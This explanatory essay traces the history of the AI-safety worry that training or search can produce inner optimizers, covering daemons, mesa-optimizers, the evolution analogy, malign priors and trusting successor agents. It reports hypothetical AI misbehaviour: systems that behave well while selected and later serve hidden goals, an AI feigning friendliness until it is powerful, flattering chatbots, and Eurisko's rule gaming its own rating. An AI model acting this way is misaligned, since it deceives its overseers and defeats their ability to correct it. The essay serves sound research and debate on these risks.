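# Optimization daemons, unfriendly subagents and malign priors: the worry about optimizers inside optimizers before 2019

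## What is the worry about optimizers inside optimizers?

In AI safety, the worry about optimizers inside optimizers is that a search, learning or reasoning process may produce, inside itself, a second process with its own goal. Nobody picks that goal. It may differ from the purpose of the search, and the difference may not show until the second process is in a position to act. The idea took shape between 2001 and 2018, mostly on mailing lists, blogs and forums. Early writers used their terms loosely, so a few need defining before their arguments make sense.

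### Optimizers, and what they turn up

Suppose a shop owner who needs a salesperson gives each of ten applicants a week behind the counter and keeps the one who sells most. That trial is an optimizer, meaning a process that searches among possibilities (the applicants) for ones that score high on some criterion (sales). The woman who wins the job is also an optimizer. She has aims, such as paying the rent or one day opening her own shop, and she chooses among plans by how well they serve those aims. The trial is the outer process, the search that may turn up another optimizer, and she is the inner optimizer. The owner wants sales, but the saleswoman cares about them only as far as they keep her in work.

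In machine learning, settings of numbers take the place of the applicants. A neural network, the type of program behind most present-day AI, contains many adjustable numbers. Training, the outer process, changes them step by step so that the network's outputs score better on a chosen measure. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that the trained network could itself run a planning algorithm, one that predicts the results of various plans and picks the plan with the best result. There would then be two optimizers, the training procedure and the network. The shop owner knows that applicants have aims, but someone who trains a network may not know whether it has any.

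By their strict definition, a system is an optimizer only if it searches internally using an explicit representation of its objective. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimizer, because the human who designed it did all the searching. Most image classifiers are not optimizers either.

Other definitions are based on results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI, proposed a measure in the 2008 essay *Optimization*. It uses the fraction *p* of all possible outcomes that are at least as preferred as the one that came about. The power of the process in bits is log₂(1/*p*), so a process with 20 bits of power can hit a target that a random pick would hit about once in a million tries. Yudkowsky also suggested calling a process "optimizing" when its behaviour is easier to predict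 from its goals than from its mechanism. For example, anyone could foresee that the chess computer Deep Blue would win, though few could foresee its exact moves. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) also defines optimization by results, describing an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states to a small set of target states, even when something disturbs it on the way.

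If being an optimizer depends on internal machinery, then watching a system cannot settle whether it is one. Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition exists and that checking a given network would be hard. They also leave open whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent goal. The pre-2019 texts mostly do not address these questions. Their arguments depend on a system that finds new means to the same end when circumstances change, and a system could perhaps do that without a clear-cut search.

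These texts use "consequentialist" to mean a system that chooses its outputs by reasoning about their effects, not a follower of the moral theory of the same name. The saleswoman is a consequentialist. Neural network training is an optimizer but not a consequentialist, because it compares settings of the network's numbers by their error and has no model of what the finished network will do to the world. The most worrying of the early arguments concern consequentialists.

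### A wrong criterion and a wrong learned goal

Things can go wrong for the shop owner in two different ways. The winner may have sold so much because she lied to the customers. In that case the criterion was bad, and an owner who also counted returns and complaints would have hired someone else. Or the criterion may have been fine, and she served everyone honestly and well so that she could learn the trade and take the customers with her when she left. No improvement in how the owner counted sales would have revealed that plan.

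The early AI literature has many examples of bad criteria. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) describes an AI whose fixed aim is to get reward from a button that users press when the AI pleases them. It may go on to fill the solar system with ever larger stored numbers representing total reward. The AI meets its criterion exactly, but the criterion was a poor proxy for pleasing people.

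Another example is an AI trained to make humans smile that ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. This example is harder to classify because it doesn't specify what the training signal scored. If the signal scored smile-shaped patterns, the designers chose the wrong criterion. If it scored real people's smiles and the system still came to value the shapes, the criterion was right but the learned goal was wrong. Much early writing doesn't distinguish the two cases.

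Hubinger and colleagues give a clearer example of a wrong learned goal. An agent learns to navigate mazes and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. All the doors in the training mazes happen to be red, so an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn identical rewards. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent that seeks red things will go to the wrong place. Unlike an agent that gets lost, it still navigates well in the new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

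The reward in that example was correct, since the designers wanted the agent to reach doors and rewarded it for doing so. The problem was that doors and the color red always appeared together in the training mazes. Adding blue doors to the training would clear up that confusion, but not confusions between other features that still always appeared together. Hubinger and colleagues gave the name "outer alignment" to getting the criterion to match what the designers want, and "inner alignment" to getting the learned goal to match the criterion. An AI can fail at either or both.

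### Why a wrong goal can go unnoticed

The worry rests on the claim that goals and ability can vary independently, which writers on AI call the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power illustrates this. The calculation takes a preference ordering as an input, and it works equally well whether the ordering puts human welfare or red objects at the top. Being a very powerful optimizer therefore doesn't imply having decent goals, and Yudkowsky concluded that some possible minds would steer the future into regions that are not good. The thesis doesn't establish which goals a particular training process is likely to produce, and a good part of the later dispute is about those odds.

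Different goals can also lead to the same conduct. Nick Bostrom, Steve Omohundro and others cited in the philosophy paper *The Selfish Machine* hold that self-preservation and gathering resources are useful for a wide variety of final aims, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Good behaviour can also be useful for many different aims. The saleswoman who plans to leave, for example, has good reason to be the best employee in the shop until she goes.

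Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the machine version of the worry in *Open question* (2018). Suppose someone searches for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past and then relies on it for the future. The search may turn up a consequentialist that predicts well because it has worked out that only good predictors survive. When conditions change and accuracy no longer helps it, it may start giving "predictions" that serve its own ends at the user's expense. Christiano called such an algorithm a "daemon", then the usual name for an inner optimizer, especially a powerful or misaligned one.

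The red-seeking agent in the maze earns its reward because red things happened to coincide with doors, and it needs no understanding of its situation. Christiano's daemon performs well on purpose, so it has to understand that something is selecting among algorithms and want something beyond being selected. These conditions are demanding, which is why the argument applies mainly to capable systems. Where they hold, testing is much less informative, because a search that scores candidates only by their outputs gives the same score to an honest predictor and to a daemon with the same outputs, however long the test runs. Christiano wrote that it was unclear whether the problem was real, but that not knowing was already a concern for anyone who wanted a strong argument for safety and not merely a system that seemed to work.

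### Programs as hypotheses

Some of the early arguments are about prediction and need a little probability theory. A prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner assigns to hypotheses before seeing any evidence. Updating means multiplying each hypothesis's probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescaling so that the total is one. Suppose a coin is fair with probability 0.9 and two-headed with probability 0.1, and it lands heads five times in a row. A fair coin has a 1 in 32 chance of doing this, so the weight of that hypothesis falls to about 0.028. A two-headed coin always lands heads, so the weight of that hypothesis stays at 0.1. After rescaling, the probability that the coin is two-headed is about 78 per cent.

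A hypothesis can also be a computer program. If the evidence is a string of binary digits, a program that prints binary digits represents the hypothesis "the data will be what this program prints". If the program gets one digit wrong, its weight drops to zero. Yudkowsky's *Universal prior* (2016) defines a universal prior as one that assigns some positive probability to every thinkable hypothesis. The standard example starts with every program that generates digits and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length.

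One program prints 010101 and so on forever. Another prints the same thing for a thousand digits and then zeros. If the switch takes 12 extra bits of program, the switching program starts with 1/4096 of the other's weight. After a thousand digits the ratio is still exactly 1/4096, because both programs have been right every time. The digits so far give no reason to prefer either program, so only the prior separates them. The shop owner and Christiano's user are in the same position. All their candidates have behaved well so far, so what happens next depends on how much weight the untrustworthy ones had at the start.

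### Where early writers expected to find them

They looked in three places, and most of the later sections concern one or another of them.

The most familiar inner optimizers are designs that a search selects. Training a network is such a search, and so, loosely, is natural selection, which produced humans with aims other than leaving as many descendants as possible. The article *Optimization daemons*, on the explanatory website Arbital, describes the general case, in which a system under strong enough optimization may become an optimizer itself. When this happens in training, the inner optimizer is the product that the designers go on to use.

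Inner optimizers could also appear among the hypotheses that a predictor weighs. A predictor with a universal prior includes every program from the beginning, so no search has to produce them. Some of these programs simulate whole worlds, which may contain consequentialists who care what the predictor's user does. Christiano argued in 2016 that such beings might gain real influence over the predictions. A commenter on the blogger nostalgebraist's sceptical 2024 post, *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, described this as the daemon idea applied to an idealized predictor.

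The remaining place is among the helpers that an AI creates or consults. In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (2017), Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, described an agent that wants a rocket to Neptune. It can work out a design itself, or it can simulate an alien civilization and ask the aliens for one. The aliens' rocket may reach Neptune but also carry robots that work for the aliens once it arrives. The agent knows that the aliens have other goals, but consults them anyway because it judges them to be better at rockets. Its situation therefore differs from that of someone who trains a network and is surprised by the result.

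### From 2001 to the change of name

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, published in June 2001, has sections on emergent phenomena and directed evolution in an AI's goal system. On 31 December 2003, Wei Dai asked the SL4 mailing list why humans are not faithful servants of their genes, and what that meant for people hoping to build a friendly AI. Dai later republished the message as *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*, and thought that it had gone mostly unnoticed and that MIRI had probably reinvented the idea around 2016. The Arbital article probably dates from 2016, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons*, and so does Christiano's post on the universal prior. Taylor published two posts on daemons in February 2017. In May 2018, Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a daemon, and more posts on the universal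 prior followed that June and July.

In June 2019, Hubinger and colleagues proposed replacing "optimization daemon" with "mesa-optimizer", using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". They thought the old term was misleading because it had come out of discussions of humans and evolution and made people picture something human. The new term was also narrower. In deep learning, they wrote, a mesa-optimizer is a network that carries out some optimization process, not a subagent that emerges inside the network. The term fits the designs that a search selects better than it fits the beings inside a predictor's hypotheses or the alien rocket engineers. Even so, LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, came to list "optimization daemon" as an earlier name for the same thing.

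## Why did natural selection become the founding example, and what does it show?

Before 2019, natural selection was almost the only real example of one optimizer producing another. Selection favors genomes whose genes leave more copies in later generations. Over a few billion years, it produced humans, who can plan, predict and invent. Here selection is the outer optimizer and a human is the inner one.

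Humans don't plan to spread their genes, though. They want food, sex, status, friends and the welfare of their children, and once contraception let them have sex without having children, many used it. The argument about AI starts from the fact that natural selection, a very long search, produced minds that want something other than what it selected for. It concludes that a company that trains a network on a score shouldn't assume the network will want the score, or whatever the score is meant to measure.

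Nearly every step of that has come under attack since, and some of the attacks are good.

### Genes, memes and birth control

Dai's message to the SL4 list already contains the argument. *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment* cites as evidence that whole societies had fallen below replacement fertility (about 2.1 children per woman, which keeps a population level) while being wealthier than any society before them. Dai's explanation is that genes have had two ways of getting human brains to reproduce them. One is built-in desires, above all the desire for sex. Genes also came to depend on philosophy in a loose sense, meaning the beliefs children pick up from the adults around them that having a family is right, along with reasons for it. Dai put much of the emphasis on philosophy, which few later writers have done.

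Birth control stopped the desires from serving genes, because it lets people satisfy them without the reproduction that made them useful. Dai blamed the philosophy's failure on memes, which are ideas that spread from mind to mind somewhat as genes spread from body to body. Some memes lower the fertility of the people who hold them, and since the printing press they have changed too fast for genes, or the older beliefs that protected genes, to respond. Dai wrote that after hundreds of thousands of years, the best philosophical defence of fertility available was that God wants people to have children.

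This looked bad for anyone hoping to build a friendly superintelligence. Such a system would easily get around any desire or constraint its makers had hardwired, and it might find their reasons for being kind to humans as silly as Dai found the command to fill the earth. Dai saw some hope in the fact that a superintelligence, unlike a human, doesn't need memes to work. Its makers could build just one, or build several and stop them from talking to each other, especially about philosophy. If one system had many agents inside it, the makers could try to leave those agents no channel suited to passing on memes. On republishing the message in 2026, Dai thought only this hopeful paragraph had aged badly.

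The fertility evidence is weaker than it looks. A commenter on the republished post brought up John Calhoun's experiments with rats and mice, which stopped breeding normally when they lived at high density with ample resources. Philosophy can't explain that change, since rodents have none. Another commenter had serious doubts about Calhoun's work, and the first then claimed only that the few attempts to reproduce it also found fertility dropping to around replacement. Others argued over whether city life is really more crowded than a hunter-gatherer's hut. If density or cost can lower birth rates without a change in ideas, Dai's point about philosophy loses its main evidence. The point about birth control and built-in desires doesn't depend on that evidence.

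Dai largely forgot making the argument. Years later, at a MIRI workshop on a mostly unrelated subject, Dai heard people talk about inner and outer alignment and thought the distinction was new.

### Why people don't simply want descendants

The version that people did read came from essays Yudkowsky published in November 2007. Dai had asked how genes lost control of human brains, but Yudkowsky was more interested in why selection never gave those brains the right goal.

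Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) takes its title from a line by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. Fifty thousand years ago, a liking for sugar and fat steered people towards the scarcest things they needed to eat. People had the liking because, over many generations, their ancestors who liked sugar left more children than those who didn't. The taste bud itself is a molecular sensor that feeds into circuitry for wanting more of the same, and it contains none of that history. In a town full of cheap chocolate, the same sensor leads to overeating and quite possibly to fewer children. Similarly, a screwdriver's purpose was in its designer's head, and the screwdriver won't reshape itself to fit a different screw.

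A taste bud, unlike a screwdriver, works by changing what a person wants, and the person then uses all of their intelligence to get it. This is how a fixed liking for sweetness led to an ice cream industry.

Two days later, Yudkowsky published *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), which asks why people don't just want inclusive genetic fitness, biologists' measure of success in passing on genes. The measure includes copies carried by relatives, so helping a sister raise her children counts. Nobody had the concept before the twentieth century. Yudkowsky argued that a creature that wanted only inclusive genetic fitness is possible in principle. It wouldn't need a separate drive to eat, because it would know that starving would stop it from reproducing. It would give up sweets as soon as they did harm, and it would see no point in sex with birth control.

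Selection didn't produce animals that deliberately try to spread their genes, because animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. When an animal eats a sugary apple in autumn, the sugar becomes body fat that gets it through the winter, so that it can mate in spring and have young in summer. A chimpanzee can plan a step or two ahead, as when it strips a twig to fish for termites. No animal of the time could have followed the chain from the apple to the summer's young, let alone to the share of its genes in the population. But a reward for the first step could evolve, which is why the apple tastes good.

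When early humans began to reason over many steps, they reasoned about how to get the things that already felt rewarding. Yudkowsky calls this a simple hack compared with rebuilding motivation from scratch around one concept. A human engineer might have thrown out the old rewards and written "sex and fatty food usually help you reproduce" into the new planner as plain information, but selection can't reorganize a whole design like that. An early human who tried to maximize fitness without understanding, say, why people trade favours or make displays that use up resources would also have done it badly, and biologists only worked much of this out in the last century.

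*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and his longtime MIRI colleague Nate Soares, applies the same explanation to squirrels. Squirrels hide nuts because they have an urge to. In a handful of studies they lost more than 70 per cent of the nuts they hid, apparently because they mostly forgot where they had put them. A squirrel that hid nuts as part of a plan to survive and breed would presumably pick better places. Beavers, likewise, plug holes when they hear running water and ignore a leak they can plainly see if experimenters have silenced it.

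By the time Arbital's page on optimization daemons used the human case, that case already had an explanation. Selection rewards what works now, which may be only a crude proxy for the thing being scored. The proxy then persists even after the creature becomes clever enough to pursue it separately from the thing being scored.

### How much one case can prove

Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) separates claims that people tend to conflate. One modest claim is that humans don't literally optimize for fitness and regularly trade it off against other things. A much stronger one is that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness, the future wouldn't be particularly good. Soares hoped the modest claim would be uncontroversial and expected people to dispute the strong one.

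I think the modest claim is enough to refute the comforting rule that the products of a process will want whatever the process selects for.

 

One counterexample shows that the rule can fail, but not how often or how badly, and the history of life on one planet is a poor basis for estimating the odds. Squirrels and beavers are further examples of animals with crude drives, but the same process produced them all, so they don't make the sample much more varied.

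The newest full-length attack, *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) by the LessWrong writer peralice, goes further. Peralice accepts the weakest version of the argument, that a process that picks things by some criterion *can* produce things whose goals aren't to satisfy it, but thinks evolution supports nothing stronger. In peralice's view, a very broad analogy might have been a reasonable part of a best guess in 2005, when there was no capable AI to examine, but researchers can now train a network and see how its behaviour carries over to unfamiliar inputs. Peralice compares still arguing from evolution to estimating the casualties of the Russo-Ukrainian war from the typical size of wars. Peralice also objects to keeping the analogy as a teaching aid, because it makes people feel they understand AI training when they don't.

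A commenter replied that evolution is one piece of evidence, perhaps the central one, for a more general argument. If you optimize something with a great many adjustable parts until it scores well, you can't tell from the score how it is getting there, so you can't infer much about what it will do in new conditions until you study it further. That seems right, and this argument survives even if the analogy with evolution fails. But it only shows that the product's goals are an open question. Anyone who wants to conclude that they will be bad needs human evolution to resemble AI training in detail.

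### Genomes and networks

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) makes the most developed case for the claim in its title. The "sharp left turn" is a prediction, associated with Soares, that an AI's abilities will at some point leap forward across many fields at once while whatever kept it well behaved fails to keep up. Defenders of the prediction point to humans, who went from stone tools to spacecraft in very little evolutionary time.

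Pope answers that the leap came from removing an enormous waste. In most species, what each animal learns during its life dies with it, and only small changes to the genome reach the next generation. Human culture lets some of what one generation learns pass directly to the next. In Pope's rough estimate, a brain that makes two learning updates a second for a generation of 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of selection. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn survives in culture, culture moves about 100,000 times faster than the genome. AI developers don't waste their computing in that way, because they put most of it into one large training run and don't delete the result after every step.

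Pope argues that the same two-level structure explains the mismatch between human wants and fitness. Every brain starts learning afresh and continues throughout life, using reward signals and errors in its own predictions. Ancient and modern humans are therefore separate training runs of the same kind of system on different data, so it is no surprise that they turn out differently. The usual story instead has selection train humans in the ancestral environment and then release them into the modern one, as a company trains a model and then releases it.

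What the example shows depends on which parts of evolution and machine learning are compared. Pope compares the brain's reward circuitry with the training signal that developers write. Selection then looks like a developer who chose a poor signal, one that rewards eating sweet things rather than having descendants, and a person who loves ice cream has learned exactly what that signal rewards. Yudkowsky and Soares compare human desires with the drives that a network has after training. On that reading, selection's criterion never changed, yet the humans it produced acquired the wrong goals. Biology can't settle which comparison is better, because that depends on how closely a network's learned goals follow its training signal, which has to be studied in networks.

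In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu argue that trained networks do follow their training closely. The three founded the AI company Mechanize. Selection can alter only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing of what the animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the standard way to train networks, adjusts all of a network's parameters. Selection is more like someone who tunes a learning program, lets it train a network and never touches the network. Barnett and colleagues think a child's upbringing is a better parallel. A child who grows up where everyone thinks lending at interest is immoral will very probably think so too.

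Oliver Sourbut's 2022 post, listed on LessWrong's *Evolution* page, discusses the conditions under which gradient descent and natural selection are mathematically equivalent. The post doesn't by itself resolve this objection, because two processes can follow the same update rule and still differ in what they update.

Yudkowsky's 2007 explanation gives the critics some support. He wrote that selection settled for stand-ins for fitness partly because it works in small steps, and partly because early brains had no concept of fitness for a reward to attach to. Language models are different. According to a summary of Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, modern AI systems will understand human values because training exposes them to those values directly. Pope also argues, according to the summary, that selection had no chance to penalize a taste for ice cream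 because there was none in the ancestral environment, whereas developers can penalize a model that does something they didn't want.

Developers can penalize behavior they see in training, such as flattery or cheating. It is harder to observe in advance how a model will behave once it has real power over them, and that behavior worries people most. Soares used snack food to make this point on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He said a small gap between what people pursued and what was good for them became large once technology let them make Oreos and Doritos.

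Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that having the right concept is enough. The training data fit "do what's genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you're being helpful" equally well, and gradient descent tends to reinforce whichever mechanism most easily produces better scores. They think this is why chatbots have flattered users, including some at risk of psychosis. Barnett and colleagues reply that flattery is a human vice, as are the blackmail and antisemitic rants that Yudkowsky and Soares also list, so none of these is evidence of alien drives. One reader of their essay thought this was beside the point, because humans have many conflicting preferences and a superintelligent human would also be dangerous.

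Flattery is awkward evidence for either side. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that training often reinforced models for flattering people. If so, the training criterion was partly at fault, and the example is weaker evidence than it seems that goals can go wrong under a good criterion.

Pope argues that if we understand why humans made their leap, and the cause is absent from AI development, we have no reason to mention evolution when forecasting AI, even as an illustration. In Pope's analogy, one carmaker's cars explode because it fitted them with landmines for hubcaps, so other carmakers have nothing to learn from its crash data. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, since the exact mechanism rarely carries over. A commenter on Pope's essay added that humans made at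 least two leaps. Culture may explain the first, when modern behaviour appeared, but farming societies later pulled ahead of other humans who already had culture.

Mowshowitz is right that knowing the mechanism should change how much weight a past case gets, but this supports little of the analogy. The genome bottleneck explains much of the gap between what humans want and what increases their fitness. Network training has no such bottleneck, so the size of the human gap is a poor guide to the size of an AI's. The human case still shows that two goals can earn the same score as long as conditions stay the same.

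Critics of the analogy sometimes cite the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, but in *The Selfish Machine* they criticize a different claim, that AIs will themselves evolve by natural selection.

### Whether fitness was ever a target

All of this assumes that selection had a goal which humans then failed to adopt. Kaj Sotala objected in a November 2023 LessWrong post that genetic fitness measures the strength of selection and is not its target.

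Most peppered moths in England, for example, were once pale, which hid them from birds. Soot from factories darkened the trees, and dark moths took over. When the air got cleaner, the pale ones came back. Selection favoured pale moths, then dark ones, then pale ones again. "Fitness" means how strongly selection favoured each colour at the time, and any trait that spreads by selection has high fitness by definition. Someone who breeds moths for paleness is selecting for paleness, and it would be odd to say they are really selecting for fitness.

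On this view, selection actually favoured particular traits in humans, such as liking sex, wanting children and looking after them, and people still have these traits. People also had ways of limiting their families long before modern contraception, including infanticide, so weighing children against other goods isn't new. If training an AI to care about people resembles selecting humans to care about their offspring, the human record is rather encouraging.

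The defender's best answer is that the moths' colours didn't change at random. The moths that spread, pale or dark, were the ones that lived to breed, so survival and reproduction describe the process better than any list of colours does. The worry also requires only that an existing drive start producing a different result, not that a new drive appear. A system might always have had an odd goal and made people happy only because that was the way to achieve it.

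Both sides can accept that account and still disagree about how much a trained system would change in new circumstances. Sotala's reading gives reason to doubt that the system would become unrecognizable, but it doesn't show that the system would keep doing what its makers intended.

Peralice also argues that a gene, in the sense that matters to selection, is a unit of heredity, a trait that parents pass on, rather than a particular stretch of DNA. An organism that filled its cells with spare copies of its genome would gain nothing. On this view, people who say they care about passing on some of their traits but not their genes are confused, because the two are the same. Most people want there to be others like themselves in the future, so peralice concludes that most are at least somewhat aligned with selection after all.

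One commenter liked the point about genes but not the conclusion. Humans have far more babies than chance would produce, but far fewer than they could. The commenter wrote that whether to call this aligned is a matter of interpretation, but that an AI with the same relation to its training signal would probably count as misaligned.

### Whether eight billion people count as success

Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) measures evolution's success by the result rather than by what people want. If a typical great ape species scores 1 for the number of copies of its genes, humans score more than ten thousand. The fear about AI is that mismatched goals lead to extinction, which would score zero. Cannell argues that if the evolution of intelligence had commonly ended that way, we might expect to find traces, such as ruined cities built by intelligent elephants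 that stopped breeding. No such traces are known. Cannell thinks that humans' many crude, overlapping drives worked as a defence in depth, and that an animal that consciously calculated its fitness would probably have done worse.

In the replies, several commenters insisted that selection favours genes that increase their share of the gene pool, regardless of the total number of copies. One described a thought experiment in which gene A makes its carriers breed slightly more than others, but each copy in the species makes every member, carrier or not, breed slightly less. Gene B does the reverse. When the environment holds the population steady, gene A spreads to every member, even if the species dies out as a result, and gene B disappears, although a species full of B would do better.

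Another commenter objected that a gene which cut a population from a million to ten, and was present in all ten, would then have a perfect score, though people would commonly call that a failure. Cannell answered that selection also acts between groups and between species, and that this works against such genes in the long run. The critics agreed but thought this effect much weaker than selection within a species. They also objected that if you decide after the fact that a search's goal was whatever extreme thing it found, no search can ever go wrong.

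Fertility figures show how far apart the two ways of counting are. A commenter on Cannell's post put world fertility at 2.3 children per woman, against the 2.1 or so that keeps numbers level. Ignoring childhood deaths, 2.3 children per woman multiplies the population by about 1.15 each generation. After ten generations, or roughly 300 years, the population has grown about fourfold. A family line in which everyone has two children stays the same size, so its share of the population falls to about a quarter. The line has lost nothing by Cannell's count but three quarters of its share by the other, and its members chose that loss if they knew they could have raised more children.

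The same commenter thought that selection would correct this. Groups that have many children would come to make up most of the population, and in time people may evolve to love having children more than they enjoy sex. Another commenter replied that culture now changes faster than selection can act, so the correction may never catch up. Effective contraception has been widespread for only a few generations, so it is too early to know which of them is right or to treat the human case as settled.

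Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, took Cannell's side in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024), calling humans "weirdly aligned with natural selection" if selection is understood broadly enough. A commenter replied that this is at most a reason to expect that AI will eventually be very good at existing, not that it will do something close to what people tried to train it to do.

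## What did early writing say about an AI's own subagents turning against it?

An AI that builds its own subagents could check them, whereas nobody could check what natural selection was producing while it produced humans. Between 2001 and 2015, Yudkowsky and others at MIRI wrote about whether an AI would check its subagents, and whether checking would be enough to keep them from turning against it.

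### Goals and subgoals in 2001

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky is mostly confident that an AI's parts won't rebel. The AI he describes has supergoals, which it pursues for their own sake, and subgoals, which it adopts because it expects them to serve the supergoals. For example, it might study mathematics only because someone it is trying to help has asked it to.

Yudkowsky uses the term "subgoal stomp" for an AI pursuing a subgoal in a way that wrecks a supergoal. In his example, an AI that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, turns the solar system into computing hardware and kills everyone. This could happen if the AI didn't look far enough ahead to notice that people would die. Yudkowsky thought this unlikely, because an AI clever enough to rebuild the solar system should be clever enough to notice, and because smaller blunders of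 the same kind would turn up in the laboratory first. Even a crude check, such as how many grams of matter an action affects, could prompt the AI to think harder before acting. The disaster could also happen if the programmers made the proof itself a supergoal and left out their reasons for wanting it, which Yudkowsky called "sheer gibbering stupidity".

Neither version involves an inner optimizer. In one, the AI misjudges a means to its goal. In the other, its designers give it a means as its final goal, which is the same kind of bad criterion the shop owner used when he counted only sales.

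Yudkowsky comes a little closer in the passage on emergent phenomena, where he considers whether an AI that often does something for a good reason might form a habit that outlasts the reason. Suppose a programmer asks it the time every evening for eight weeks, always between 6:22 and 6:53, and then one day asks at 7:13. The AI answers 6:13, because it is used to saying "six". Yudkowsky expected an AI to see such habits as faults and guard against them, for instance by recording which subgoal each shortcut serves, so that it can drop the two together. Like the human taste for sugar, such a habit outlives its usefulness, but it doesn't plan anything.

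People also asked Yudkowsky whether an AI that was curious in order to help humans might come to prefer curiosity and abandon the humans. Yudkowsky replied that this makes sense for a person but not for an AI of this design, in which a single decision process chooses every action by how well it is expected to serve the supergoals. Yudkowsky wrote that subgoals "do not have independent decisive power".

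That answer works as long as a subgoal is only an entry that the decision process consults. It fails if the AI gives the subgoal to a program that makes its own decisions, because that program could turn against the AI, much as a shop owner's saleswoman could open a rival shop.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* quotes an awkward case. Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in 1983, invented rules of thumb and rated how much each was worth. One rule quickly reached nearly the highest possible rating. Lenat's team found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a new conjecture got a high rating. Lenat finally put a small part of the code where the rules couldn't change it. Yudkowsky thought that sealing off the goal system would work only for early AIs, and that a more mature one would recognize such tricks as bad for its goals. The Eurisko rule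 had no plan to cheat, so it wasn't an optimizer, but it got a very high rating without doing anything useful.

### A chess tournament

The clearest inner optimizer in the 2001 text comes from what Yudkowsky calls directed evolution. Someone makes many copies of an AI, changes them at random, keeps the ones that win at chess and repeats. Yudkowsky predicted that whatever supergoals the AI began with would collapse into the simplest one that wins games, "Win at chess". Even if the original AI wanted to reproduce and played chess only because winners get copied, the wish to reproduce would disappear, since it doesn't help an AI win. The AIs would evolve an instinct to protect their pawns but none to protect their memory hardware, which no opponent attacks.

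With enough computing power, this might produce a superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't be friendly and admitted he didn't know what it would be.

This prediction is nearly the opposite of the one in Yudkowsky's 2007 essays, where selection gives animals goals that only roughly track fitness. The chess players end up wanting exactly what the tournament rewards. They are dangerous because the tournament rewards so little, which means much of the fault still lies in the criterion.

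Yudkowsky's main advice was not to use evolution. Anyone who insisted on it should start with an AI that already cared about people and have it screen the mutants for damage to their goals. The AI should use two screens, the first meant to catch everything and the second stronger still, and everyone should abandon the tournament if anything ever got past the first. Elsewhere in the text, Yudkowsky discusses the goals of the whole AI going wrong, rather than those of a part of it, and expects that such an AI would pretend to be friendly until it was powerful enough to stop. As a remedy, Yudkowsky proposed a "flight recorder", which stores every input so that investigators can later replay the AI's history and look for the moment when it decided to hide something.

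Yudkowsky later told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. One commenter in *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, a LessWrong thread about whether *Creating Friendly AI* was still worth reading, agreed that it was obsolete but said they knew people at Yudkowsky's institute who found points in it that nobody had made elsewhere.

By 2004 Yudkowsky had become harsher about evolution, which *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists among the ways to wipe out the human species. The same page calls the problem of keeping an AI's goal fixed while the AI rewrites itself "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint", which turned out to be wrong.

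### Trusting a successor

An AI that rewrites its own code is in effect building a new agent and handing control to it. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) asked when an agent would approve of building another much like itself, with similar goals. They called such agents "tiling" because each generation repeats the pattern of the last, like tiles on a floor.

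Suppose an AI runs a chemical plant and may open a valve only after it has proved, in some formal system of logic T, that opening the valve is safe. It wants to build a second AI with the same rule to work nights, and since building is an action too, it must first prove that the night AI will be safe. The attempt goes like this:

1. The day AI reads the night AI's code and proves that the night AI will open a valve only if T proves that opening it is safe.
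2. To conclude that the plant will be safe, the day AI also needs the premise "if T proves that opening this valve is safe, then opening it is safe".
3. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, shows that T can prove a premise of that form only if T also proves the conclusion, here that opening this valve is safe.
4. So the day AI can trust the night AI about a valve only if T already proves that valve safe. To trust it about every valve, T would have to prove them all safe, including any that would blow up the plant.

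The proof of the theorem is related to the liar paradox. Suppose T proves "if T proves that valve 5 is safe, then valve 5 is safe". Logicians can construct a sentence S that is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves S, then valve 5 is safe". If T proved S, it would also prove that it proves S, and from those two it would prove that valve 5 is safe. T can carry out this reasoning about itself, so it proves "if T proves S, then T proves that valve 5 is safe". Combined with the assumption, that gives "if T proves S, then valve 5 is safe", which is equivalent to S. So T proves S, and therefore proves that valve 5 is safe, without anyone having inspected the valve.

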